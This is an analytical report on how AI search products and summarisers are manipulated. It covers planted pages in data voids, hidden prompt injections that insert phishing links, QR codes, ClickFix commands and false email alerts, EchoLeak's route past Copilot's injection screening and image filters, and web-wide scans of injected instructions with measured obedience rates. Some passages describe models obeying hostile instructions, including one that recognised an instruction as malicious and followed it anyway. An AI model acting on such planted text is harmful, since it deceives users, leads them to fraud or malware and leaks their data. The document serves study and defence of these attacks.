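| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 4 | 31 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 21 | 44 | 4 | 16 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 11 | 29 | 2 | 13 |
| Copilot (shows no separate list) | 14 | 12 | – | 11 | 6 | – |
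| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 6 | 14 |

When the queries were keywords, 48% of the 700 answers came with at least one harmful address, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. When the queries were questions, the figures were 44% and 30%. Luo and colleagues conclude that plain-language questions are safer, which was clearly true of ChatGPT. But the total number of high-risk answers fell only from 169 to 165, because Grok, Doubao and Kimi did worse with questions.

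Every query came from the wording of a harmful page, which made that page unusually likely to appear in the results. These percentages therefore do not measure the odds of meeting a fraud in an ordinary search.

The audit measured how often each product retrieved harmful addresses separately from how often it cited them. ChatGPT retrieved about three harmful addresses per keyword search, more than most of the other products, but cited only 13.2% of them in its answers. Perplexity retrieved fewer but cited 70.7% of them.

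Luo and colleagues also took harmful addresses that a product had returned and entered each one as the whole query. Of 217 addresses that had at first appeared only in the list of consulted pages, 135 (62%) now appeared in an answer with no warning. When a product answers an ordinary question, it reads many pages besides the harmful one. An address specifies which page to read, and Luo and colleagues suspect that models simply follow that request. The grading also raises the figure, because an answer about an address will almost always mention it. Even so, a cautious person who pastes a suspicious link into an assistant instead of opening it may get a summary of the fraudster's own description of the site.

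In two further tests, Luo and colleagues planted content themselves, using made-up names and no search engine optimisation. They first published documentation for a fictional cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that had users send their secret key to the site. Perplexity reproduced the code with all eight models they tried and told users where to insert their key. They then built an "official" site for an invented subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation that described itself as official and the original as untrustworthy. With every model, Perplexity treated the imitation as genuine and attached warnings to the original.

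### What the defence gained and cost

Luo and colleagues' defence is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it. GPT-4o checks the text for signs of fraud, and a classifier trained on 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing, checks each link. The program keeps the original answer and adds warnings and safer alternatives, so it protects only people who read the warnings. In a test on 70 high-risk answers, 12 remained high risk, compared with 64 when GPT-4o was used alone with the same instructions.

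But the program also raised many false alarms. Among the 1,069 addresses in those answers, it wrongly flagged 368 harmless ones and missed 14 harmful ones. Luo and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 34%, calculated as a share of all the addresses. The rate among harmless addresses is about 55%, leaving out Grok, whose figures do not add up. People would probably learn to ignore a warning that appeared on half of all harmless links.

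It's unclear how often current products cite harmful addresses. *GEOHunter* (2026) reviews later audits of AI search, most of which measure other things, such as the credibility of cited sites or the number of AI-generated pages among them. It also notes that these audits start from the answers, so they cannot establish who produced the cited pages.

### One false article about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's AI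 Overviews and Gemini app repeated his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may only have been slower to find the article.

Germain had picked a question that almost nobody asks and almost no page answers, so his article had no competition in the search results. The models had also learned nothing in training that contradicted it. Google says it limits AI Overviews for such questions, known as data voids, but it showed one for this question.

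The test does not show that one article could change the answer to a contested question, such as which bank is safest or what a large airline's telephone number is. Even slight competition may have stopped a second attempt. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article ranking herself first at a later contest, but the assistant she tested still named Germain. He guesses that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim by then, even though he said in the BBC article that the claim was false.

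Germain also found commercial cases, which are closer to contested questions. Gizmodo reports that AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's claim that its sweets had no side effects, and that answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold investments drew on the companies' own press releases. These examples show that promotional text can reach AI answers to questions people do ask, but they don't show how often this happens.

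The products soon changed their answers about hot dogs. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that by 23 February ChatGPT no longer used the article and Gemini called it satire. When Gizmodo asked, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source.

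None of this proves that the companies fixed the underlying weakness, because by then many articles explaining the hoax were online. Germain had also published a made-up ranking of traffic police officers by hula-hooping skill. Google's AI Overview repeated it when his Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation. Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

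### Larger tests of questions with few answers

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) turned Germain's stunt into an experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They prepared 56 questions on which the web had little reliable material, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro the questions in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, a figure that combines placement and adoption and includes a few responses that only listed the page.

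The products attached a warning to about 27% of the planted material they used or cited, so roughly 22% of all responses passed it on without one. Asking a sceptical question helped only slightly. Guerra and colleagues found no clear difference between the products, though a modest one could have gone undetected in their sample.

Where the researchers hosted the page mattered more. The success rate was 42.3% for pages on an established domain or on a new domain that the researchers had submitted to search engines. Including new sites that the researchers had not submitted lowered the average to 31%.

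A fraudster who relies on data voids has to find people who will ask the question. In the estimate of expected victims, a question about hot dog champions has a high chance of placement and adoption, but almost nobody asks it. Guerra and colleagues describe how an attacker could create demand by praising an invented supplement in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. A worried parent who did so would find only the attacker's pages. News events also open data voids on their own, because people search for details before reliable reports exist. Guerra and colleagues measured only what happens once a user asks, not how many people such a campaign would persuade to search.

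In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined the best places for an attacker to post. They collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search products, four serving mainly English speakers and six serving mainly Chinese speakers. Each product's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The researchers then tried to publish on 22 platforms connected with commonly cited domains, and found it fairly easy both to open an account and to post on 15 of them.

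The researchers invented a concept and wrote about it on platforms that the products already favoured. Eight of the ten products cited the posts within seven days, the fastest after about 24 hours. In a separate comparison on topics with little competition, the researchers' own WordPress sites received no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's personal site did far better, possibly because of its age or his name, but neither test was designed to find out why.

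Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing company $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The company published 13 posts, and one product cited some of them within an hour. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages, and they do not claim that anyone could reliably steer arbitrary answers this way. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that all four English-language products cited the invented concept, but that posts on other topics mostly failed to appear.

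### Which publishers AI search cites on political questions

Researchers can estimate exposure to planted content without planting any. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, sorted cited sites by their "content-injection barrier", meaning how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Forums, social media and self-owned sites have a low barrier. News organisations and companies have a medium one, because editors check what appears, and universities and governments a high one. The researchers counted political parties' own sites separately. The measure of exposure is then a simple share:

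exposure = citations of low-barrier sites ÷ all citations

The low-barrier group includes sites that imitate trusted publishers, since anyone can register a domain and copy a newspaper's design. The Doppelganger influence operation ran more than 700 such sites. A model that classifies a page only by its text and layout could mislabel a copy as the original, so the measure depends on who owns the site.

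In September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 280 questions about the policies and ideology of nine Japanese and five American parties. They asked each model every question five times, for a total of 4,200 answers. Low-barrier sites received 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese parties, compared with 7.2% of GPT-5's citations on Japanese parties. All three models cited a party's own site much more often for Japanese parties (61% to 63% of citations) than for American ones (27% to 44%).

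*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) reports a follow-up with new questions and 3,861 answers, collected in May 2026. Low-barrier sites received at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations for both the United States and Japan. They received 12.9% of the citations from a newer Gemini model, 2.5 Flash, for the United States and 17.2% for Japan. Gemini's American figure is less than half its 2025 level, but the model and the questions both changed, so this may not be an improvement. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap between OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products.

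The AI search products cited a party's own site less often when asked about ruling parties than when asked about opposition parties. For the Republican Party, the only American ruling party in the data, the party's site made up 0.9% of citations in Claude and in Gemini, compared with about 20% for the opposition parties' sites. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed. However, most of the citations that replaced the party's site went to news organisations and companies, where a fraudster can't simply open an account and post.

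The models cited nearly the same mix of publishers for each of the three user profiles the researchers gave them: someone who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. If that holds elsewhere, an attacker would not need to tailor a page to each kind of reader. But the profiles were short written descriptions covering only political knowledge and ideology, and every question named the party and the topic. Location or saved memories could have a larger effect.

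A citation of an open site shows an opportunity for an attacker, but it is not evidence of an attack. Citation counts can also overstate how much these sites shape the answers. For Japan, low-barrier sites received 17.2% of Gemini's citations but accounted for only 9.8% of the cited text in its answers.

### A hidden instruction shown to twelve assistants

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test that did not involve search. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and wrote a review page with two traps: a visible but unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months, and an instruction, hidden from human visitors, to praise the earbuds and add a code to the answer. Each assistant got its own unlisted copy of the page, with its own code. The testers pasted in the address and asked whether there was anything to know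 before buying.

The method is sound for what it measures. The server's log recorded which assistants opened the page, so the testers did not have to rely on the assistants' own accounts, and the unique codes ruled out coincidence. Nine of the twelve assistants opened the page. Mistral, one of the nine, added the praise and the code to its answer, contradicting the criticisms it had just summarised. Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user about the hidden instruction.

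The unsupported battery claim succeeded more often than the command. All eight assistants that answered from the page mentioned the claim. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE stated it as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek described it as unverified or anecdotal. This fits the laboratory finding that false evidence succeeds more often than hidden commands, although the testers had deliberately made the command obvious.

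The log also helped identify errors that no attacker had caused. Perplexity opened the page twice and both times told the user that it could not, yet its suggested follow-up questions repeated the battery claim. Copilot and Meta AI never opened the page. Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name, and Meta AI produced a buying guide for earbuds it had no information about. Without the log, a tester could easily have blamed the planted page for some of these errors.

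### Why live tests are hard to repeat

Each assistant in that test except Perplexity had only one run. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The rewritten search queries can also differ, which can change the pages retrieved. If a product repeated a planted claim in 30% of runs, a single run would miss the problem 70% of the time, five runs 17% (0.7⁵), and ten runs 3%. Eight of the nine assistants that opened the earbuds page did not obey the instruction, but any of them might do so in another run.

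Repeated runs on one afternoon reduce this source of error but leave others. The runs all use much the same search index, which may have changed a week later. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some products took more than five days to cite a new post, so a tester who checked once on the second day would have recorded a failure. Companies also change their models and filters without announcing it. When a result disappears, an outsider usually can't tell whether the company fixed a weakness, blocked one page or changed something unrelated.

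Publishing a test can also spoil it. After Germain's article appeared, anyone who asked about hot dogs was testing how the products handled a famous hoax. Luo and colleagues' audit is hard to repeat for a different reason. Phishing sites seldom last long, so the team finished testing within five days of collecting the addresses. They released their queries but withheld the harmful addresses for safety. Another team could run the same queries today, but many of the harmful sites have probably gone.

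## Demonstrations of phishing links and commands inside summaries

Security researchers often test whether an outsider can make an AI product do something dangerous at all. They adjust a page or an email until the attack works, then publish the result. This proves that the attack was possible on one product at one time. It doesn't show whether criminals use the attack or how often it would succeed, because the researchers seldom count their failures. Most of them also work for companies that sell security, so they have a commercial reason to publish alarming successes rather than failed attempts.

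The aim in most of these demonstrations is to put something in the answer that the user will click, scan or run.

### How a page's link becomes ChatGPT's link

Chatbots commonly write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to format plain text as headings, links or images. The chat interface converts this markup into what the user sees. *ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published in May 2026, describes how ChatGPT's interface did this even with links and images from a web page that ChatGPT had just summarised. The answer did not indicate that they came from the page.

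Permiso's researchers added an instruction to the introductory page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They worded it as a layout rule that required every answer to contain a summary followed by an account notice they supplied. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and chose the option to summarise it with ChatGPT. According to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, this option sends the page's content to the chatbot. ChatGPT summarised the project and then added the false notice. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

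The layout rule may have helped because it looks more like an ordinary user's request than a familiar attack. According to Ye and colleagues, models have learned to resist familiar attack patterns. But Permiso did not compare different wordings on ChatGPT or report how many attempts failed.

Unlike the traveller who gets a telephone number from a search summary, the victim of this attack has already opened the page, though they may not have read it. The attacker doesn't need a search engine to pick the page for an AI summary but does need people to visit it and ask for a summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people open the page, 1% of them ask ChatGPT to summarise it, the instruction works half the time, and one in twenty of the people who see the false notice click the link:

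100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 25

### A false alert, a QR code and a tracking image

In Permiso's first version, the notice reported a new device on the user's account and offered a link. The user is harmed only if they believe the notice, click the link and type a password or other details into a fake page. The browser's warnings still work, as they do for any phishing link in a summary. Hovering over the link also reveals the address, and a password manager may not offer the password on an unfamiliar domain.

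The second version replaced the link with a QR code, a square pattern that a phone's camera reads as a web address. ChatGPT's interface fetched the image from the researchers' online storage and displayed it in the answer. The user has to scan the code with a phone, open the address and enter their details. This takes more effort than a click, so fewer people might do it. But the desktop browser never opens the address, so the browser's warnings, the password manager and an employer's web filter on that computer can't act on it. The phone's browser may still warn about a known phishing site.

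In the third version, the user only had to ask for the summary. Each time ChatGPT's interface displayed the answer, it requested an image from a server the researchers controlled. The request disclosed the user's IP address (which identifies their internet connection), the type of browser, the exact time and, in some cases, the page the request came from.

This third outcome is also the least harmful. Permiso suggests that an attacker could use the details to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT, and then prepare a second attack. If the attacker owns the page, its server will have recorded most of the same details when the user opened it. The attacker would learn more from the image if the page were on somebody else's site, such as GitHub, where the attacker can't normally see visitors' IP addresses. Permiso did not demonstrate using the image to take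 any text from the user's conversation.

### Why the interface makes the notice more convincing

An attacker's text gains the credibility of the product that displays it, a problem Permiso calls "trust transfer." A notice about a new device on the reader's account would look out of place on a page about a software project, because the page's author has no access to that account. In ChatGPT's answer, the same notice looks more professional and appears to come from OpenAI, which holds the reader's account and might plausibly send such a warning.

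A false telephone number in a search summary gains credibility in a similar way, but it responds to the traveller's question. The account notice is unrelated to the user's request, which might make some people suspicious. Permiso did not test the notice on users, so it has no measurements to support its argument about how people would react.

eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) advises people who want summaries to request them only for trusted websites. This would not have protected someone reading Permiso's test page on GitHub, a reputable site where anyone can publish. The article also recommends treating links, images and QR codes in a summary as untrusted unless the user can verify their source. That advice would cover the GitHub case, although it asks users to distrust items that the interface presents as its own.

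### Whether ChatGPhish still works

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of ChatGPhish. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says the technology news site The Register reproduced it on the day Permiso published, but The Register's article does not describe such a test. OpenAI eventually classed Permiso's report as a duplicate of an earlier one, so someone else may have found the same weakness, though that is weaker evidence than a published test.

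It is also unclear whether the attack still works in December 2026. eWeek saw no sign of a fix two days after publication. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment, but its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) does not report a reply. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix since then, though it could have made one without saying so.

Antipov (2026), in *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции* (roughly, "A way out of ChatGPT's isolation mode"), reports that the security company Check Point displayed a false update in ChatGPT and found a way to steal conversations through a pop-up window. OpenAI has fixed this related problem, but it may not have fixed the weakness Permiso described.

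### When ChatGPT opens the page itself

Tenable (2025), another security company, had already demonstrated a version in which the user never opens the page. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker leaves an instruction in the comments under a blog post. When the user asks for a summary of the blog, ChatGPT's browsing component reads the comment, and the answer includes a message urging the user to click a link to a phishing site. Tenable got past ChatGPT's safety check for links by routing the link through a Bing address.

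Tenable's blog-comment demonstration is closer to an attack through AI search than ChatGPhish is, because the victim sees only the answer. The attacker doesn't have to own the blog or break into it, since visitors write the comments. Tenable also used a Bing address to extract a user's data, including stored memories, which would do far more damage than disclosing an IP address.

The user in Tenable's phishing example still named the blog for ChatGPT to summarise. In an ordinary search, ChatGPT would have had to find the blog and open it. Tenable found that ChatGPT tries to answer from search snippets alone and may open some of the pages if the snippets are not enough. An instruction far down a comment section might therefore never reach the model, even if the blog appeared in the results.

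### Steps that install malware

ClickFix is a fraud in which criminals persuade people to run a harmful command on their own computers. The victim might see a fake error message or security check that tells them to fix the problem by copying a line of text, opening a box in Windows that runs commands, pasting the line and pressing Enter. The command downloads malware. Because the victim runs it, the criminal doesn't need to find a flaw in the victim's software or send an infected attachment.

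In 2025 the security company CloudSEK adapted this fraud to AI summaries. Its researchers built a web page with a few harmless paragraphs about muscles, nerves and the immune system. They also added ClickFix steps, styled to be invisible to human visitors, and repeated them dozens of times so that they would make up most of the text the model received. Another hidden passage instructed the model to reproduce the steps word for word and ignore everything else.

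CloudSEK names two summarisers that passed on the steps, the commercial product Sider.ai and a browser extension it built itself. It also mentions tests on other tools, including email clients, but doesn't name them or give their results. It reports that in most tests the summary contained only the planted steps. Sometimes the summary also described the visible text, so instructions for resolving an unspecified computer problem were followed immediately by a description of research on the immune system.

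That odd combination is a weakness in the demonstration. ClickFix depends on the victim believing that something needs fixing, but someone who asks for a summary of medical research has no reason to believe that. A page about a common Windows error would be a better disguise, although CloudSEK did not report testing one. The user also has to do more than in the phishing examples, because they must copy the command, open the right box and run it.

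CloudSEK presents the method as a way to deliver ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. But it used a harmless test command and did not report asking anyone to follow the steps. It also concludes that any summariser that receives a page's unfiltered code is vulnerable. That claim is too broad to rest on two named tools, one of them CloudSEK's own, and CloudSEK acknowledges elsewhere that results may differ on other models. It also warns that attackers could spread such pages through search engines and forums, but in its tests the summariser already had the page.

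Criminals have exploited people's trust in ChatGPT to carry out a ClickFix attack. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware*, reports a campaign that the security company Huntress discovered. The attackers created a custom chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on ChatGPT's real website, which lets users build and share their own versions of the assistant. The chatbot sent people to a fake security check on another site, which told them to run a malicious Windows command. The malware could give the attackers access to files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone. This case is better evidence than any laboratory demonstration that criminals are interested in exploiting such trust, but it did not involve an AI system summarising a page that contained planted text.

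A summary can also lead someone to grant permission rather than run a command. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack on BrowserOS, an open-source browser in which an AI agent can act for the user. Instructions hidden in a legitimate-looking article produced a summary that misled the user into approving an authorisation step. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### The same attacks in email summaries

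An attacker can also send the planted text straight to the victim by email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack that another researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in AI systems. The email contained an instruction that the recipient could not see. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a telephone number to call.

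As with the traveller's false airline number, the user only has to believe the answer and make a call, so there is no link for a filter to inspect. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each recipient still had to act. Unlike ChatGPhish, this attack has a published reproduction by an outsider. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* repeated it and also got Gemini to include links to phishing sites. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of criminals using the method (TechBriefly, 2025).

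Whether a planted instruction works can depend on which part of a product the user opens. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes attempts to plant a false security alert in summaries by Microsoft's Copilot assistant. With Outlook's "Summarize" button, Copilot refused to summarise an email with an obvious instruction but behaved less predictably when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot panel beside the message usually ignored the instruction. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to add the planted text. Testing only one of these interfaces could therefore have made Copilot look either safe or highly vulnerable. According to Permiso, Microsoft reproduced the problem and finished fixing it in March.

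A planted instruction can also change the facts in a summary without adding anything to click. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test that Gibney ran for the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an email summariser using Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it two emails that looked almost identical to a reader. One contained hidden text, which made up nearly half of what the model received. All ten summaries of that email gave a false meeting time and a false invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. They also left out a real deadline and never mentioned the hidden text. None of the ten summaries of the clean email contained the false details.

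Gibney set the criteria for success before the test and included a clean comparison, which most demonstrations lack. But the perfect score is weak evidence of how commercial products would behave, because Gibney deliberately left out the usual protections. The test also used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words, so the ten runs are closer to one repeated result than to ten independent tests.

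The most serious email case is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the planted instructions, adding an image to its answer and putting confidential information in the image's web address. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

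The attack had to defeat several protections to get that far. Its wording evaded a program that screened for injected instructions, and an alternative link notation got past a filter that removed outside links. The interface also blocked images from unapproved sites, so the attackers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment, but it could not work until the employee asked Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

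EchoLeak and Permiso's tracking image both relied on an interface that loaded images automatically. EchoLeak was far more dangerous because Copilot could read the employee's emails and files and put their contents in the image's address. An AI search engine with no access to private documents can leak less, but it may still expose the user's conversation and stored memories.

Greshake described the image route in 2023, and *Trust No AI* (2024) cites an earlier Copilot attack that hid inbox data in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, EchoLeak in May 2025, and in March 2026 the one Permiso found. All three attacks began with an email containing planted instructions and ended with a link or image in Copilot's answer, but their details differed, so fixing one did not prevent the next.

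## Scans of the web for instructions aimed at AI systems

To find out how many people are trying attacks like ChatGPhish on real websites, several teams have searched large collections of web pages for instructions addressed to AI models.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named server, usually one website). Having a language model read that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions.

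Many people who write such phrases are explaining prompt injection, not attempting it. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches by hand, in groups where the context was the same, and threw out tutorials, sample code and news articles. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without this check. A header is information that a server sends along with a page and that the browser does not display, and an order to ignore instructions has no ordinary use there. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 turned out to be real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages:

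9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because a site owner who adds an instruction to a template or server setting adds it to every page at once.

Khodayari and colleagues then searched for the same phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These totals don't show how common the practice is, because the researchers retrieved only servers that already matched. The instructions are also less varied than the totals imply. Half of the hosts carry the same instruction, to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, which may be the work of a single operator or piece of software. Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

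The true number is certainly higher. A list of English phrases misses other languages, unusual wording and text inside images. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a site that shows its instruction only to AI systems would have shown Common Crawl's crawler a page without it.

### Pranks, notices and attempts to steer the answer

The researchers grouped the instructions by purpose. The table covers all three sources, and its rows add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes.

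| Purpose | Typical request to the model | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Output random numbers or nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content | Do not train on this text or reuse this biography | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | Put a telltale phrase in the job application | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
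| Manipulating reputation | Praise this product or cite this page | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | Reveal the operator's instructions or passwords | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like site owners trying to annoy the companies that copy their work. One page combines a request for random numbers with a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Another asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. A summary made up of random numbers would be useless to readers but wouldn't cause them to lose money.

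Reputation manipulation, the category that matters most to someone who reads only the summary, makes up about a tenth of the instructions. Of these, 1,040 are meant to promote content or a product, 502 to get positive reviews and 48 to get a job candidate recommended. No category covers phishing links or false telephone numbers.

Two of the ten most common templates would also affect a reader directly. One, on 540 pages, says the page is the authoritative source on its topic and tells the model to trust no other. The other, on 359 pages, tells the model to send users to a named site instead. Each template appears on a single host, so at most two site owners are responsible for the 899 pages. Even if all these pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up fewer than one in a million of its pages.

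The second template may not be hostile either. Khodayari and colleagues removed site names from their published data, but the security company Forcepoint describes a very similar instruction on a live page, in nearly invisible one-pixel text, that directs users to the page's own site. A site owner who wants to win back visitors from AI summaries would write this, but so would a fraudster with a fake shop, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the instruction is hostile.

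Site operators placed 80.6% of these instructions in Common Crawl, and people posting material such as job advertisements on a platform placed 17.6%. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages, were in comments and forum posts. The archive therefore contains few counterparts to Tenable's attack through blog comments, though the pattern might differ on social media.

The instructions tend to stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive and found that, of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an instruction. Phishing sites rarely last that long, so this fits standing notices and forgotten jokes better than fraud campaigns. Instructions were also less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and comparatively uncommon on banking and air-travel sites, so a traveller looking for an airline's phone number is less likely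 than most to encounter one.

### Where the instructions are

About 70% of the 15,387 instructions are in parts of a page that a browser never displays: headers, code comments, metadata and structured data meant for search engines. Headers hold 7,887, slightly more than half of the total. The remaining 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, where text is normally visible. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 34% of these instructions were gone. Most of the rest were concealed, for example by matching the text colour to the background or placing another element on top, and only 236 were visible.

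An instruction that is invisible to people may not reach a model either. In a small test described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it by different methods. The text extractors he tried kept every piece of text and ignored the styling, so four of the instructions, including one in white text on a white background, came through as ordinary sentences alongside the collection days. The other two, in a code comment and in the description attached to an image, did not come through.

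Many AI search products pass extracted text to the model, so the most common places to hide instructions on the web may be among the least effective against them. Instructions in HTTP headers are even less likely to work, since whether a model sees them depends on the tool that fetches the page. A newer scan by Andrews, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (2026), suggests that most headers addressed to AI systems are harmless. It examined 217 million responses in Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites that send such headers, but only 30 injection attempts. Most of the headers point to an llms.txt file or to a service that agents can use, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026). Signals Corps, the security company that published Andrews's scan, also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. Hostile manifests like those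 that worked so well for Qian and colleagues are still very rare on the real web.

### How often models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 differently worded instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read every answer. One of the formats, the "snapshot", is a structured description of the page as the browser renders it.

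| Format given to the model | Obeyed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) obeyed the instructions 8.0% of the time when reading plain text, the highest rate for any group. The other groups obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time on plain text. The 13 models included GPT-5.4 but none from Google or Anthropic.

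Structure probably helps because the page's code shows when something is odd, such as a sentence that sits in a comment or is set one pixel high. Without the code, the same sentence looks like part of the article, as it did on Saxton's council page.

Some of the apparent benefit comes from failed runs, though. Page code is long and overflowed the context of several models, which then produced nothing usable and so could not follow any instructions. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4% and the rate for raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%. The snapshot gives the fairest comparison with plain text because it caused few errors, and its rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate. The true gap may be wider, because stripping the code usually removes headers and comments too, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models in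 the plain-text runs.

In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a search product read ten pages per question, picked at random from the web, and obeyed instructions at the plain-text rate:

questions that meet an instruction = 10 × 8 per million = 1 in 12,500

questions in which the model obeys = 1 in 12,500 × 0.039 ≈ 1 in 320,000

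Most of those would produce nonsense or a copyright notice. Real search engines favour popular sites rather than picking pages at random. Such instructions are rarer on popular sites, but an unusual question can lead to obscure pages where they are more common. An attacker who wants to reach people asking about one small airline needs only one page that turns up in their searches, and an average over the whole web cannot rule that out.

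### Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint

Google published its own sweep of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were educational material about prompt injection. The real instructions included pranks, requests to add helpful context to a summary, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site lured AI systems to a page of text that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, and judged them crude. They appeared to be the work of individuals running experiments, and used none of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published.

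News coverage focused on one figure in Google's report, a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also counts only instructions for theft and destruction as malicious. It classifies instructions to promote a business as search engine optimisation, though these are more likely to mislead the reader of a summary.

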